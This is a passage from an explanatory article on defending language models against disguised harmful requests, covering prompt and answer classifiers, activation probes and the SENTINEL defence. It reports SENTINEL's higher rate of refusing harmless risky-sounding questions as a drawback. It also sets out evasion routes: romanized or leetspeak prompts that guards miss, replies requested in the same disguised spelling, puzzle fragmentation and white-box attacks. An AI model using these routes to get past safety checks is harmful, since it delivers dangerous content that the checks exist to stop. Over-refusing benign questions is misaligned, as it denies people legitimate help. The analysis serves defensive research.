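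The pinyin examples are a weak pair because the harmless one is an English sentence about pinyin, while the risky one is entirely in pinyin. A guard could tell them apart without reading pinyin. A better counterpart would be a harmless question written entirely in pinyin, such as how to change one's own password. The actual training data may include such pairs. The researchers had 74 open models write many more examples of each threat and instructed them to make the harmless ones resemble the risky ones. After filtering and translation into other languages, 508,675 of the 935,405 training prompts were harmless.

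On the researchers' main benchmark, the largest version of the guard missed 1.4% of risky prompts and, judging by its published precision, flagged about 4% of harmless ones. On a second benchmark, adapted from five published collections, it missed 2.4% but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. The strongest competing guard flagged nearly three-quarters of them. These harmless prompts came from collections of attacks and count as harmless because at least four of seven models classified them that way, so some are probably borderline.

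Li and colleagues report results by type of threat, not by disguise, and they put pinyin in a broad category with role-play and false claims of authority, so their results don't show how well the guard handles pinyin. They also didn't train a version without the harmless counterparts, so we can't tell how much these contributed. Harmless counterparts may not be enough by themselves, since the Russian guard HiveTraceGuard-Pro was also trained on them and still raised more false alarms on romanized text.

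### Checking the answer

If someone asks for an apple pie recipe in leetspeak, the model will usually reply in normal English, so a classifier can judge the reply without deciphering the request. Judging the reply also avoids some unnecessary blocking, because a model that misreads a dangerous question may give a harmless answer, such as a dessert recipe.

Li and colleagues also tested their guard on nearly 30,000 answers. The largest version missed 0.6% of the harmful ones and flagged about 2.6% of the harmless ones. Of the eight competing guards that can check answers, six had a higher F1 on answers than on prompts. Llama Guard 3, for example, scored 83.6 on answers and 67.7 on prompts. This doesn't prove that answers are easier to judge, because the two benchmarks cover different threats, and the answers involve only dangerous instructions or code and leaked passwords or keys. The results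 also don't separate answers to disguised prompts from other answers, so they are not direct evidence about script variants.

Checking the answer helps much less if the answer is disguised too. A user can ask for a reply in the same spelling as the request, and many people who write in Roman Urdu prefer a reply in Roman Urdu. Suppose a model answers every harmful request, its prompt guard misses 60% of the romanized ones, and its answer classifier misses 10% of harmful answers in standard spelling. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, 6% of the romanized harmful requests produce a harmful answer that passes both checks. If the model also replies in romanized text and the answer classifier misses 60% of those replies, the share rises to 36%. In practice, it would probably be higher, because the words that cause errors in the prompt guard are likely to recur in the answer and cause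 errors in the answer classifier. A disguised answer can also make the model less likely to refuse, as GPT-4's results with Base64 suggest.

A check on the answer may also come too late, after an agent has already deleted a file or fetched a web page. Li and colleagues therefore treat it as a backup to the check on the prompt.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe, the simple classifier of activations described earlier, doesn't need a readable answer. A probe on the chat model uses the same activations that produce the answer, so it doesn't depend on whether a smaller guard model can read the spelling. If the chat model understands a romanized request well enough to help with it, there is a reasonable chance that its activations also contain signs of the harm.

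This argument is largely untested for script variants, because *Minionese* reports probe results only for ordinary translations. A probe trained only on standard spelling might also miss the same harm in a different written form, as several guard models did.

Li and colleagues put similar classifiers, which they call heads, on their guard instead of on the chat model. Each head takes the guard's activations at the last token, e, and calculates

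h = ReLU(LayerNorm(W₁e + b₁))

z = W₂h + b₂

W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are numbers learned in training. LayerNorm rescales the values, and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero. The result h has 64 values, and z has two scores, one for "risky" and one for "not risky". Training changes only the head, not the guard. On prompts, the heads of the largest version had an F1 of 96.4, compared with 97.0 when the guard wrote out its reasoning first. They took 57 milliseconds per prompt instead of several seconds.

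The researchers also added heads to Llama Guard 3 without changing the underlying model. Its miss rate on their prompts fell from 47.5% to 5.9%, so its activations contained useful information that its labels didn't reflect. F1 rose from 67.7 to 85.2, which the paper presents as a large improvement, but these figures imply that the false alarm rate also rose, from about 2% to 23%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

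Heads take so little compute that a developer could train a separate one for each written form. Running 50,000 of them added only about 9 milliseconds in the researchers' test. Each head would still need harmful and harmless examples in its written form, and it could work only if the underlying guard can interpret the text.

### Matching the request to the answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, combine the prompt, the answer and the model's activations in a defence called SENTINEL. They assume that an answer reveals what the user really wanted, however elaborate the prompt is. If a prompt hides a question about baking bread in a long pirate story and the answer is about flour and ovens, the bread must be the point. SENTINEL works as follows:

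1. Every ten tokens, pause the answer. Divide the prompt and the answer so far into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and average the model's activations in each window.
2. Give each window a weight, so that the heavily weighted parts of the prompt and the answer have similar meanings.
3. Use the weights to extract the important words from both texts. Make several extracts of different lengths and keep the two that differ most.
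4. Run the extracts through the model and measure how strongly they activate the refusal direction. If the average exceeds a threshold, stop the answer and refuse.

The weights in step 2 minimise

pᵀAq − 0.25(pᵀBp + qᵀCq)

Here p and q contain the weights of the prompt and answer windows, respectively. A contains the distances in meaning between prompt and answer windows, so the first term is small when the selected windows match. B and C contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. Subtracting the terms with B and C rewards variety and prevents the method from putting all the weight on a single pair.

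Chen and colleagues tested SENTINEL on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, against seven kinds of attack. None of the attacks respells words by sound or shape. The closest one breaks a harmful request into fragments and hides them in a puzzle. The table shows how often this attack succeeded and how often the models wrongly refused harmless questions that sound risky.

| Model | Puzzle attack, no defence | Puzzle attack, SENTINEL | Risky-sounding questions refused, no defence | Risky-sounding questions refused, SENTINEL |
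|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.3% | 2.0% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.7% | 4.7% | 7.4% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 20.8% |

The researchers explain that the prompt was in fragments but the answer was fluent, so the answer revealed the subject. The attack rarely succeeded even without a defence, because the models had trouble solving the puzzle. SENTINEL had a much larger effect on some attacks that leave the request readable. An attack that adds a long misleading context succeeded against Mistral 90.3% of the time without SENTINEL and 0.7% with it.

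The main drawback is that the defence refuses many more questions that only sound dangerous. It refused 20% to 34% of them, which would frustrate people who ask about medicines or computer security, although several competing defences refused even more. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts stayed between 1.6% and 3.1%.

SENTINEL could plausibly work when the request is romanized and the answer is in standard spelling. Models seem to represent at least some romanized words much like their native-script forms, so the windows could match, and the extract would include readable words from the answer. But unusual spelling can use more tokens, so a five-token window might contain only one or two words.

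If the answer is romanized too, the extract contains no text in standard spelling. The defence then works only if the refusal direction responds to romanized text, and its failure to do so may be why the request got through.

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks in which someone with full access to the model tries to defeat SENTINEL. One version only pushed the model to start its answer agreeably. This disrupted the matching, but the answers often went off topic or turned into gibberish. The other version kept the answer on topic, which revealed the intention. Each version succeeded less than 7% of the time. The researchers didn't test answers in disguised spelling, which could stay on topic and be useful to a human reader while giving the defence much less to recognise.
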